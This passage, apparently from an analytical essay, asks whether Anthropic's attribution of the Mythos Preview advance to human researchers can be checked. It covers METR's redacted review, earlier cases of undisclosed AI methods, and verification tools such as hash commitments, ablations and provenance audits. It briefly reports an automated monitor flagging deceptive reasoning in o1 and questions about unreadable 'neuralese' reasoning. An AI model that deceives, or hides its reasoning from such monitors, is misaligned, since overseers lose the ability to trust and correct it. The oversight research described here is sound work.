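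For the November assessment, Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its broadest conclusions freely. It had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

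The estimates of algorithmic progress are probably the most important omission for anyone testing the April explanation. METR saw internal estimates but could not describe them, and outsiders can only infer such figures from guesses about compute. If a discovery caused the jump, training methods should have improved suddenly before Mythos Preview, and even a rounded figure for each half-year might have shown whether they did.

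The loss of the bottleneck analysis is also serious, because that analysis bears on whether the speed-up can continue. Readers know that METR found no obvious obstacle, but not which obstacles it considered or how close any came to slowing the work. METR also explained that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

Mowshowitz inferred from the redactions that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. This is plausible, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had relied on most. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The redacted evidence may have made METR more confident without being decisive.

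METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to Brinsa. McCandlish conceded that the cuts would make the work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and rivals might use them to speed up.

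A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full text. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to hand over the missing information. White said it was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons applies to a given cut. White called the difficulty of checking METR's work a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

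The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted the case against publication, but argued that it did not rule out confidential disclosure to a committee whose job is to scrutinise AI. This is a good reply to the reason Anthropic gave, because a parliamentary committee does not develop models and so could not use the information to speed up its own. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, but White did not raise that concern in the letter.

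### The early-warning threshold

On the same day as its assessment, METR published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arises.

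For this review, METR could compare the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic put its speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Less than two" is literally true of 1.97, but a reader would probably imagine a gap wider than 1.5%, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone with access to the private report could have made this complaint.

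Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold since then depends partly on the baseline. Cotra explains that the July policy compares the present pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. METR's baseline is the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow stretch. If Anthropic had earlier sustained a pace 20% above that average, METR's figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6 when measured against the policy's baseline. Cotra nevertheless concluded from METR's public assessment that the threshold "has already been crossed".

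Cotra works at METR and studies the same question as the reviewers, but did not take part in the assessment. The confidentiality agreement kept Cotra from seeing the unredacted version. Cotra's conclusion is useful as an expert reading of the public findings, but it does not show what the hidden evidence implies.

### Questions chosen in advance

Redactions are only one limit on what reviewers can learn. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes the work behind METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. METR gathered much of its information through a written questionnaire.

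METR had to decide what argument it wanted to make before it could ask for evidence. Every question needed an obvious connection to the danger that AI systems might act against their developers' wishes. METR could ask whether models reasoned in "neuralese", an internal code that people cannot read as they would English. All four companies answered that they did not use designs of that kind. METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, though open questions like that might have revealed a problem nobody at METR had thought of.

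METR's contacts also sent the answers to their superiors, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed them before METR received what Cotra calls "a Very Official Response". The companies could redact whatever they had shared. For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the information. When the group could finally talk to more of its peers, those peers raised new considerations and new ways of looking at the evidence, some of which might have changed the investigation if they had come earlier.

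The *Frontier Risk Report* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is reassuring about the answers METR received but does not cover the questions METR could not ask.

These limits would be especially damaging in a review of an attribution claim. If reviewers asked in a questionnaire whether earlier models had significantly helped with an advance, Anthropic could honestly answer no. If the researchers had let Claude choose which of their ideas to test, the reviewers would learn this only if they asked about it. Talking openly with the researchers or reading their chat logs would be much more likely to reveal it. METR's autumn interviews were therefore a real improvement, even though Anthropic redacted much of what they helped METR understand.

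Cotra thinks outside review can achieve a great deal, and is especially keen on reviewers working inside companies. The main alternative in practice is a company's own account of itself, which is much weaker. METR's two reviews of the automated research sections each corrected or sharpened a public statement by Anthropic, and both times METR needed private information to do so. Reviewers can also disclose that something important is missing, which a company has little reason to do on its own.

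A review is more useful when it includes evidence as well as a verdict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators published only a verdict, readers would struggle to tell a careless or overly friendly evaluator from a good one, and companies would have an incentive to choose the friendliest.

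METR came closer to this standard in August, when it investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the findings about as well as its authors can. The November assessment lacks much of the key evidence, so its readers cannot do the same.

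Cotra also points out that AI companies mostly learn about each other's work from public documents, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. Cotra wants more detailed publication partly so that companies can copy each other's safety practices. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because competitors could also use such documents to copy its methods for improving models. Sharing safety practices and protecting these methods conflict less when the evidence concerns who made an advance, because a dated record of how much the researchers used Claude need not explain the method they found.

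## Earlier cases of AI results announced without their methods

Developers were announcing AI results without disclosing their methods long before Mythos Preview. How well outsiders could check a result depended mainly on its type. Outsiders can test a predicted protein structure against the right laboratory measurements, or a formal proof with the right software, without knowing how the developer trained the model. A claim that an AI system designs better chips than engineers do is much harder to test, because the comparison involves private designs. Outsiders can usually run their own tests on a language model, but they learn little from the scores about how its developer achieved them.

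### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested computer predictions of these shapes every two years. The organisers collect shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and give the competing teams only the amino-acid sequences. Assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes without knowing which team made which prediction.

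DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, won the 2020 contest, CASP14, with AlphaFold 2. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best team's was 2.8. The lead was so large that some organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated, according to a news report in *Science*. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, therefore set an extra test, using a protein whose shape Lupas's group had failed to work out in ten years. With AlphaFold's prediction, the group made sense of its old measurements in half an hour.

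When DeepMind announced the result on 30 November 2020, it only outlined its method and promised a peer-reviewed paper. Jumper and colleagues published that paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, seven and a half months later, along with the code for running the system. They had also removed parts of the system one at a time and retrained it to see how much each part contributed to its accuracy. Many parts contributed, and no single one accounted for the improvement. Claims about what caused an improvement need this kind of test, because nobody could have worked this out from the contest scores.

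By the time the AlphaFold 2 paper came out, David Baker's group at the University of Washington had used DeepMind's brief public account to build RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate. DeepMind did not release its training code, so another group wrote new code and trained a copy from scratch, called OpenFold, which matched the original. OpenFold is the most complete confirmation in any of these cases, because outsiders reproduced the result by following the published method.

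Google DeepMind was less open with AlphaFold 3, which it announced in May 2024 with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that develops drugs. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, and the companies reported that it was at least 50% more accurate at this than existing methods. *Nature* published the paper with a detailed outline of the algorithm but without the code, which the journal normally expects. Roland Dunbrack, one of the reviewers, had asked for the code but had not received it.

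Outsiders could use AlphaFold 3 through a website, with a daily limit and a short list of permitted small molecules. They could not try it on new drug candidates, the use of most commercial interest. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. DeepMind said it had to balance scientific access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery commercially. It soon promised to release the code within six months, and released it for academic use in November 2024. By then, Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had already released their own systems based on the published description.

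The AlphaFold 3 paper described most of the method, so the protest over it was mostly about the lack of a way to test the result. With Mythos Preview, a few outsiders could test the model, but the public got no description of the advance.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can ever break down. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that it can. The company published a write-up and a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof states the theorem in precise code and spells out every step, and a small program then confirms that each step follows from the rules. If the proof passes, readers only have to check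 that the theorem in the code is the one they care about, without having to trust whoever wrote the proof.

Checking a formal proof can still take expert judgement. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, says that a formal proof is highly sensitive to how its author formulates the theorem, and that human experts often have to check the formulation. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the Navier–Stokes proof is correct but appears to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole.

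The origin of the ideas is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. They used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, extensively and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started training its new model on 28 August. On 1 September it heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and it set its AI agents to work on all the open ones. The agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in about 88 hours, and formalising it in Lean took another 17.

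Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. According to his account, quoted in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI replied that the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. OpenAI later denied any ties to the other research, according to Mills (2026), *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. But Popular AI (2026), *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, reports that OpenAI initially could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. There is no evidence that their private work trained the model that found the proof.

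The breakthrough came 13 days before training began, so the drafts could have been in the training data, but the dates do not show that they were. By OpenAI's own account, rumours helped to prompt the attempt. A team that hears that someone has solved a problem knows that the problem is worth a large amount of compute, even if it learns nothing about the solution. OpenAI may therefore have benefited from other people's work even if none of that work reached the model. The Lean check cannot rule out either kind of benefit, because a copied proof would pass it as well as an original one.

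OpenAI also reported a "step change" in the internal model's performance. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, it added that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September, 24 days after training began. The pace surprised the company's mathematicians. This is the closest parallel to the Mythos Preview jump because OpenAI reported a sudden improvement without describing the training behind it.

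The model was good enough to attempt the Millennium problems about four days after its training began. Pre-training a frontier model usually takes months, so OpenAI had presumably started from an existing model and improved it. The timing does not show whether the improvement came from a new idea, a great deal of compute or research by earlier models.

Mathematicians have asked AI developers to release much more than proofs. AGMAI, an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, surveyed the field and received over 600 replies before publishing its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group wants developers to disclose the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result. Developers who release many results at once should also explain how they chose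 the problems and how many similarly difficult ones the model failed to solve. The group would prefer that developers not test advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

A week later OpenAI released a large batch of results from the same model and followed part of this advice. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of many of the proofs, 10 summaries of the model's reasoning, and statistics on how many problems OpenAI had attempted. The number of attempts matters because a model that solves 100 problems out of 150 is far more reliable than one that solves 100 out of 10,000, even though the 100 proofs would look the same. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. These disclosures all concern how the model found the proofs. OpenAI published nothing about how it had trained the model, and AGMAI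 had not asked for that.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, which describes two attacks that its researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could describe both without putting anyone at risk.

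Of these two results, the HAWK attack was easier to check. It takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* explains. The AES attack is a subtler speed-up, and checking it takes a formal proof, experts or both.

In December, AI companies withheld details of their findings as well as their methods. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had consulted the government closely about what to disclose.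 They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries.

The companies said only that the discoveries came "in recent months", which is too vague to show how quickly their unreleased models acquired this ability.

The public could not check the finding, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed it. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new and valid. This is much better evidence than the companies' word, since the agency has expertise and does not sell AI models. But it had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Martin does not report whether it checked the mathematics itself. Whitehouse also referred questions about who made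 the discovery to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Britain therefore confirmed that the weakness exists, but did not establish whether an AI model found it, how the model did so or how its developer gave it the ability.

Outsiders also cannot judge how serious the problem is. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, points out that neither the companies nor the US government has explained whether the weaknesses break the algorithms completely or only undermine some of the assumptions behind them. Without an explanation, speculation grew increasingly dire. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had received a briefing. In a post reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he called the matter "a big deal" and advised readers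 to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of encryption.

People who knew more responded in different ways. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption immediately, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own moves forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems. Nobody outside the briefings can tell whether these choices reflect different views of the danger or only different systems to protect.

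### Google's chip designs

A modern chip contains many large memory blocks and millions of smaller components. Engineers try to arrange the blocks so that the wires between them are short and the chip is fast, compact and efficient. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported that an AI system that learned by trial and error could do this in under six hours. They also reported that its layouts were as good as or better than those of human experts, who took months. Google used the system to help design its own AI chips, called TPUs.

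Google kept those chip designs confidential and did not release the system's code with the paper. In January 2022 it published much of the code, but not the TPU data or a version of the system already trained on other chips. Because the claim was a comparison with rival methods, anyone testing it also had to decide which methods to include, how much computing power to give each and which chips to use.

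In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, wrote their own versions of the components that Google had not released. They found that simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the good ones, often did better than Google's system. They also found that Google's code took starting positions from a commercial design tool, which the original paper had not made clear. Igor Markov, another chip design researcher, raised further objections in *The False Dawn*. *Nature* attached a warning to Google's paper while it investigated, and Kahng withdrew a favourable commentary that the journal had published alongside it.

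In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Google's researchers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that Cheng and colleagues had not pre-trained the system, although the original paper had stressed the benefits of pre-training. They added that Cheng's team had used about a twentieth as many programs to collect practice data, had stopped training too early and had tested the system on older types of chip. By then *Nature* had finished its investigation and let the original paper stand, with an addendum describing the method in more detail.

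The complaint about pre-training is valid, because a replication that leaves out an important part of a method can't refute it. But Google did not release a pre-trained version until September 2024, three years after the paper and more than a year after the San Diego study. Cheng and colleagues could have pre-trained their own version, but they didn't have Google's chip designs to train it on, so Google could have objected to that version as well. Withholding part of the method made the result hard to test fairly, which was not true of AlphaFold 2 or the proofs.

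Google's best evidence is that it kept using the system for several generations of TPU, which it would be unlikely to do if the system made its chips worse. But this does not show that the system beats the best alternatives, because nobody outside Google has seen how those alternatives would have performed on the same chips.

### GPT-4, o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In 2020 OpenAI published the size of its GPT-3 model, 175 billion parameters, and described its training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, gives many test results but leaves out the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" but did not say which reason applied to which omission.

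Outsiders could still test GPT-4 and check claims about it without knowing how it was trained, and some of those claims did not hold up well. OpenAI had reported a score in the top 10% on a simulated US bar exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Martínez found that this percentile appeared to come from a comparison with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it before. Compared with people who sat it in July, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays.

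Much less became public about GPT-4's method than about its results. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the model had about 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI did not confirm the figure. Researchers who study how compute affects progress have had to rely on estimates like this for GPT-4, one of the most important models of the period.

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model. It solved 74% of the problems on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students, at the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem. Results improved with more training and with more time to work through each problem, but the chart showing this had no figures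 for compute, and OpenAI did not publish the details of its training method. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor them.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a comparable method just over four months later. One version of its model, R1-Zero, starts from an ordinary pre-trained model and goes through a simple cycle:

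1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, with its reasoning.
2. A program checks each final answer and rewards the correct ones. It also rewards answers in the right format.
3. Training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the answers that scored above the group's average, and less likely to reason as it did in the rest.

R1-Zero's success rate on the same examination rose from 15.6% to 71% during training, without any human examples of step-by-step reasoning. The full R1 model, which did use some examples, reached 79.8%, and DeepSeek reported 79.2% for the finished version of o1. DeepSeek also released the model's weights, so outsiders could test it.

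DeepSeek showed that a fairly simple method was enough to produce such a jump, but not that OpenAI had used that method. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, partly confirmed it by writing that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, without revealing which ideas or what else had gone into the model. Similarly, if a rival published a method that reproduced the Mythos Preview jump, Anthropic's account would be more plausible, but this would not show who had made the discovery at Anthropic.

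DeepSeek's method passed peer review by eight experts at *Nature* in September 2025. During the review, the company added details about its data and disclosed that the reasoning training had cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying model. The review could not fully settle whether R1 owed some of its ability to OpenAI's models, because text from those models is common on the internet and DeepSeek's training data probably included some. DeepSeek denied deliberately copying OpenAI's reasoning. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer at Hugging Face, could not be certain, but thought that other groups' replications made it unlikely that the method needed OpenAI's outputs.

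This case was far more open than Mythos Preview, with a published method, public weights and outside reviewers, but some doubt remained about where the ability came from. Other people can test whether a published method works, but they would need the training data and development records to find out what the developer relied on when it first made the model.

### Less disclosure across the industry

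Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, and published it in 2017. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. Seven current and former research scientists described stricter vetting and a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. One of them said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had held back a paper that compared its Gemini models unfavourably with rivals. If this is accurate, outsiders cannot assume that the company withholds only its best methods.

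Secrecy of this kind is harder to notice than a gap in a system card, because outsiders have no announcement to question. A six-month delay is also long compared with the lead a secret can provide. DeepSeek published its response to o1 in less than six months.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman, Bommasani and colleagues, scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose about their main models. In the December 2025 edition, the average fell to 40 points from 58 the year before. Companies disclosed especially little about their training data and training compute. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, although IBM does not compete to build the most capable models. Among the companies that do, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

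The 18-point fall overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers had revised the questions and added several companies. The index also measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true or useful. A company could earn credit for describing its training compute without giving evidence about which change made its new model better.

### What remained unknown about the cause

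In most of these cases, outsiders got good evidence about the result, sometimes within hours, but evidence about what caused it usually came later and was weaker.

| Case | Evidence about the result | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Blind contest | Full method and tests of its parts after seven and a half months; outsiders retrained it |
| AlphaFold 3 | Restricted website, then code after six months | Detailed description from the start |
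| OpenAI's proofs | Lean check | Some reasoning summaries and compute figures; nothing on training |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Confirmation by the British and US governments | None |
| Google's chip designs | Disputed replications; continued use at Google | Partial code, with a pre-trained version after three years |
| GPT-4 | Public tests | A leak that OpenAI did not confirm |
| o1 | Public tests | An outline, and a comparable method from a rival |

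AlphaFold 2 is the only case in the table in which outsiders reproduced the whole process, from method to result. DeepMind had academic reasons to publish and, at that time, little commercial reason to withhold its method. When a method was commercially valuable, developers usually disclosed it later or in less detail. The result alone was never enough to establish its cause, even when a computer could check the result with near certainty.

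### Secret methods as safety evidence

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the human origin of an undisclosed advance as one reason to conclude that AI had not sharply accelerated its research. None of the developers in these earlier cases seems to have argued for a safety conclusion in this way.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was also above trend. METR tested early versions for 15 days and found that o3 surpassed its projections, with a time horizon of about an hour and a half. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI described the training only in outline, as large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The company's safety advisers used tests of what the models could do to decide that they had not reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because that decision did not depend on who had come up with the training method, outsiders could dispute it by running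 better tests.

For the first version of o1, OpenAI had an automated monitor read the model's hidden reasoning in about 100,000 test conversations, and reported that the monitor had flagged fewer than 1% as deceptive. Outsiders could not repeat this check because OpenAI did not let them see the raw reasoning. But the evidence concerned the model's behaviour, and a reviewer with access to the reasoning could have checked it by reading a sample of the conversations.

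The GPT-4 report contains another near-precedent. OpenAI had predicted some of the model's performance from much smaller models, and it argued that such predictions are important for safety. But it withheld the compute figures outsiders would have needed to repeat the calculation. However, OpenAI presented the method as a promising tool for the future and did not use the prediction to argue that GPT-4 was safe to release.

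The cryptography statement is the closest case, because Anthropic and OpenAI used secret evidence to reassure people. They wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, which nobody can verify without knowing what they are. But two governments that knew of the discovery gave the same reassurance. The companies were also asking people to act as though the danger was real, and spending their own money to replace their encryption sooner.

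With Mythos Preview, the secret evidence supported the conclusion that was more convenient for Anthropic, and no outside reviewer had publicly endorsed that conclusion. AlphaFold 2's predicted structures would have been just as accurate if DeepMind had been wrong about why the system worked. But if Anthropic was wrong about who made its advance, AI may already have been speeding up the company's research in a way that its safety policy was meant to detect.

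## Ways to check a claim without publishing the method

Anthropic could let outsiders test much of its explanation for the Mythos Preview jump without revealing the advance. It could publish the date of a discovery, the size of its effect or an auditor's finding about who made the discovery. Some of these techniques cost almost nothing, while others are still far too expensive to use on a frontier model.

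### Hash commitments

A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, called the file's hash. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody can work out the file from its hash or find two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret document now and the document later, and anyone can check that they match.

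Anthropic already does this for software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published the same day as the Mythos Preview system card, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described some flaws only in general terms because nobody had fixed them yet. They published a hash of each report or exploit and promised to replace it with the document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw.

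A developer could do the same with a research record. Suppose critics suspect that Alder 3, the imaginary company's previous model, invented the training method behind Alder 4. Alder can answer them if it prepared early enough:

1. On 3 March, a researcher writes a memo describing the method.
2. Alder adds a long string of random characters to the memo, so that nobody can test a guess about its contents by hashing the guess.
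3. Alder computes the hash and publishes it that day in a newspaper, where the company cannot change it later.
4. On 1 June, Alder starts training Alder 3.
5. Two years later, when the method has lost most of its commercial value, Alder publishes the memo and the random characters. Anyone can hash them and compare the result with the newspaper.

If the hashes match, someone had written the method down almost three months before Alder 3 existed, so Alder 3 did not invent it. But Alder 2 did exist in March and might have invented it. The match also does not show that the memo is true, because a memo that falsely credited a researcher with Alder 2's idea would match just as well. Carlini and colleagues warn that a commitment proves nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty".

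Alder could also publish the memo but withhold a chat log from the day before in which Alder 2 suggested the method. To guard against this, Alder could hash its whole research archive every week, including its staff's conversations with AI models. If it later deleted a log before giving the archive to a reviewer, the hash would no longer match. This check would not detect the omission of conversations that never entered the archive.

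The date of a commitment is only as reliable as the evidence for when the commitment became public. Anthropic keeps a ledger of its commitments on software flaws, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Withdrawn entries stay in the ledger, so outsiders can see when Anthropic has dropped a commitment. But the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. In a dispute about whether a person or a model had an idea first, outsiders should rely only on the date when they could first see the hash.

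Anthropic can no longer settle the argument about its April advance by publishing a hash of its research notes. A hash published now would show only that the notes exist now. Even reliably dated notes could settle the argument only if they were older than every Claude model good enough to have helped.

For future models, commitments would also make claims about trends more credible. Anthropic could commit to its list of benchmarks before training a model, and to each score right after measuring it. When it later published the list and scores, outsiders would know that it had not chosen the tests or revised the numbers after seeing the trend.

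### Supervised ablation

An ablation measures what one part of a system contributes by retraining the system without that part. In a supervised ablation, an outside reviewer watches a developer train models with and without its secret advance, then publishes only the size of the difference.

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = compute needed with the old method ÷ compute needed with the new method, for the same result

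The result is often a target loss, where loss measures how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on. If the old method takes 3 × 10²² operations to reach the target and the new one takes 10²², the new method needs a third of the compute, a threefold gain.

This number would show how much of Mythos Preview's jump above Anthropic's old trend the secret advance could explain. The jump was equivalent to very roughly a threefold gain in effective compute. If a reviewer found that the advance gave a threefold gain at the model's full size, it could explain the whole jump. If the gain was only 1.2-fold, most of the jump must have come from something else, such as a larger training run.

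But a reviewer would have to rely on smaller models, and the gains measured on them can be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A small-scale test would therefore have badly underestimated the transformer's advantage at larger scales.

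Other gains shrink as models get larger. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested alternatives to AdamW, the standard rule for adjusting a model's numbers during training. The best alternatives made training about 1.4 times as efficient for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as efficient for models with 1.2 billion.

A reviewer should therefore measure the gain at several sizes and publish all the results. Suppose Alder's method gives gains of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9 when the old method uses 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations. The gain is growing by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will reach about 3.7 at 10²⁷ operations, roughly the scale that outsiders have guessed for Mythos Preview. That would more than account for a threefold jump. If it stops growing, it will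 stay at 1.9 and account for a little over half of the jump, measured in doublings of effective compute. The largest test would use only about a thousandth of the full budget, so much of the uncertainty would remain.

The developer could also exaggerate the gain by running the old method with poor settings. Wen and colleagues found that tuning a single setting, the learning rate, in a widely copied recipe made training a small model up to twice as fast. A developer that tuned only its new method could therefore report a twofold gain even if that method were no better than the old one. The reviewer should insist that both methods be tuned equally. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two methods can flip partway through training, so the reviewer should compare the models at the end.

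If an advance consists of several changes, the reviewer should also test them together. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the gains from individual changes multiply to a 21.7-fold gain, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. A developer that published only separate ablations would make its research look much more productive than it was.

The reviewer has to read the code to make sure that nothing else differs between the two versions, and will learn the method by doing so. The public sees only a few numbers. Rivals would also find out that a gain of that size is possible, which might encourage them to look for it, but the developer already told them nearly as much by announcing a breakthrough.

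### Provenance audits

An auditor can use records made at the time to reconstruct where an idea came from, which an ablation cannot show. The auditor first breaks the advance into its main ideas and decisions, then searches for the earliest trace of each in dated notes, code history, experiment logs and conversations with AI models. The auditor interviews the researchers only after building this timeline, then compares their accounts with it.

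Suppose an Alder researcher asks Alder 3 on 8 March why a training run is unstable, and the sixth of its eight suggestions is a rough version of what becomes the key idea. The researcher skims the list and forgets about it. On 10 March the idea comes to them, and they write it in a notebook. They later give that date in an interview, honestly and with the notebook entry to support it. An auditor who reads the chat log will reach a different conclusion about where the idea came from than one who doesn't.

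There is good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* describes a METR trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks. They took 19% longer when they used AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster.

AI tools have improved since then. In February, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original group now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. It thought the true benefit could be much higher for developers and tasks not included in the experiment, but still warned that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

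In a later survey by METR (2026), the median technical worker reported that AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group studied, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind. If so, people's answers depend on what they have heard about AI as well as what they have experienced. Anthropic's researchers knew that their company needed to decide whether AI was speeding up its research, and some of them stood to get credit for the advance.

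These studies measured productivity rather than memory of where an idea came from, so they do not show that Anthropic's researchers were wrong. But they are a good reason to want records as well as interviews. In interviews, researchers can explain a cryptic note or describe a conversation that nobody wrote down.

Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems' extensive logs can make their work easier to audit than the same work by people. But an auditor who counted only written evidence would tend to give AI too much credit. An idea that a researcher had in the shower may leave no trace until the researcher types it into a chat window, and it may then look like a joint effort in the log.

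Two of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose, the surveys on high-stakes decisions and the lists of what AI may do without human approval, would make these audits easier. If a dated list shows that no model was allowed to start a large experiment on its own in March, the auditor can rule out some versions of events without reading any logs.

The auditor could publish the findings without describing the method. A report might state that the main idea first appeared in a researcher's notes, not in an AI conversation, and that an AI model wrote most of the code for the trials. This would be much stronger evidence for Anthropic's claim than its own summary of its interviews. But the auditor would still have to judge how much later the advance would have come without AI, because that can't be settled from records.

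### Delayed disclosure

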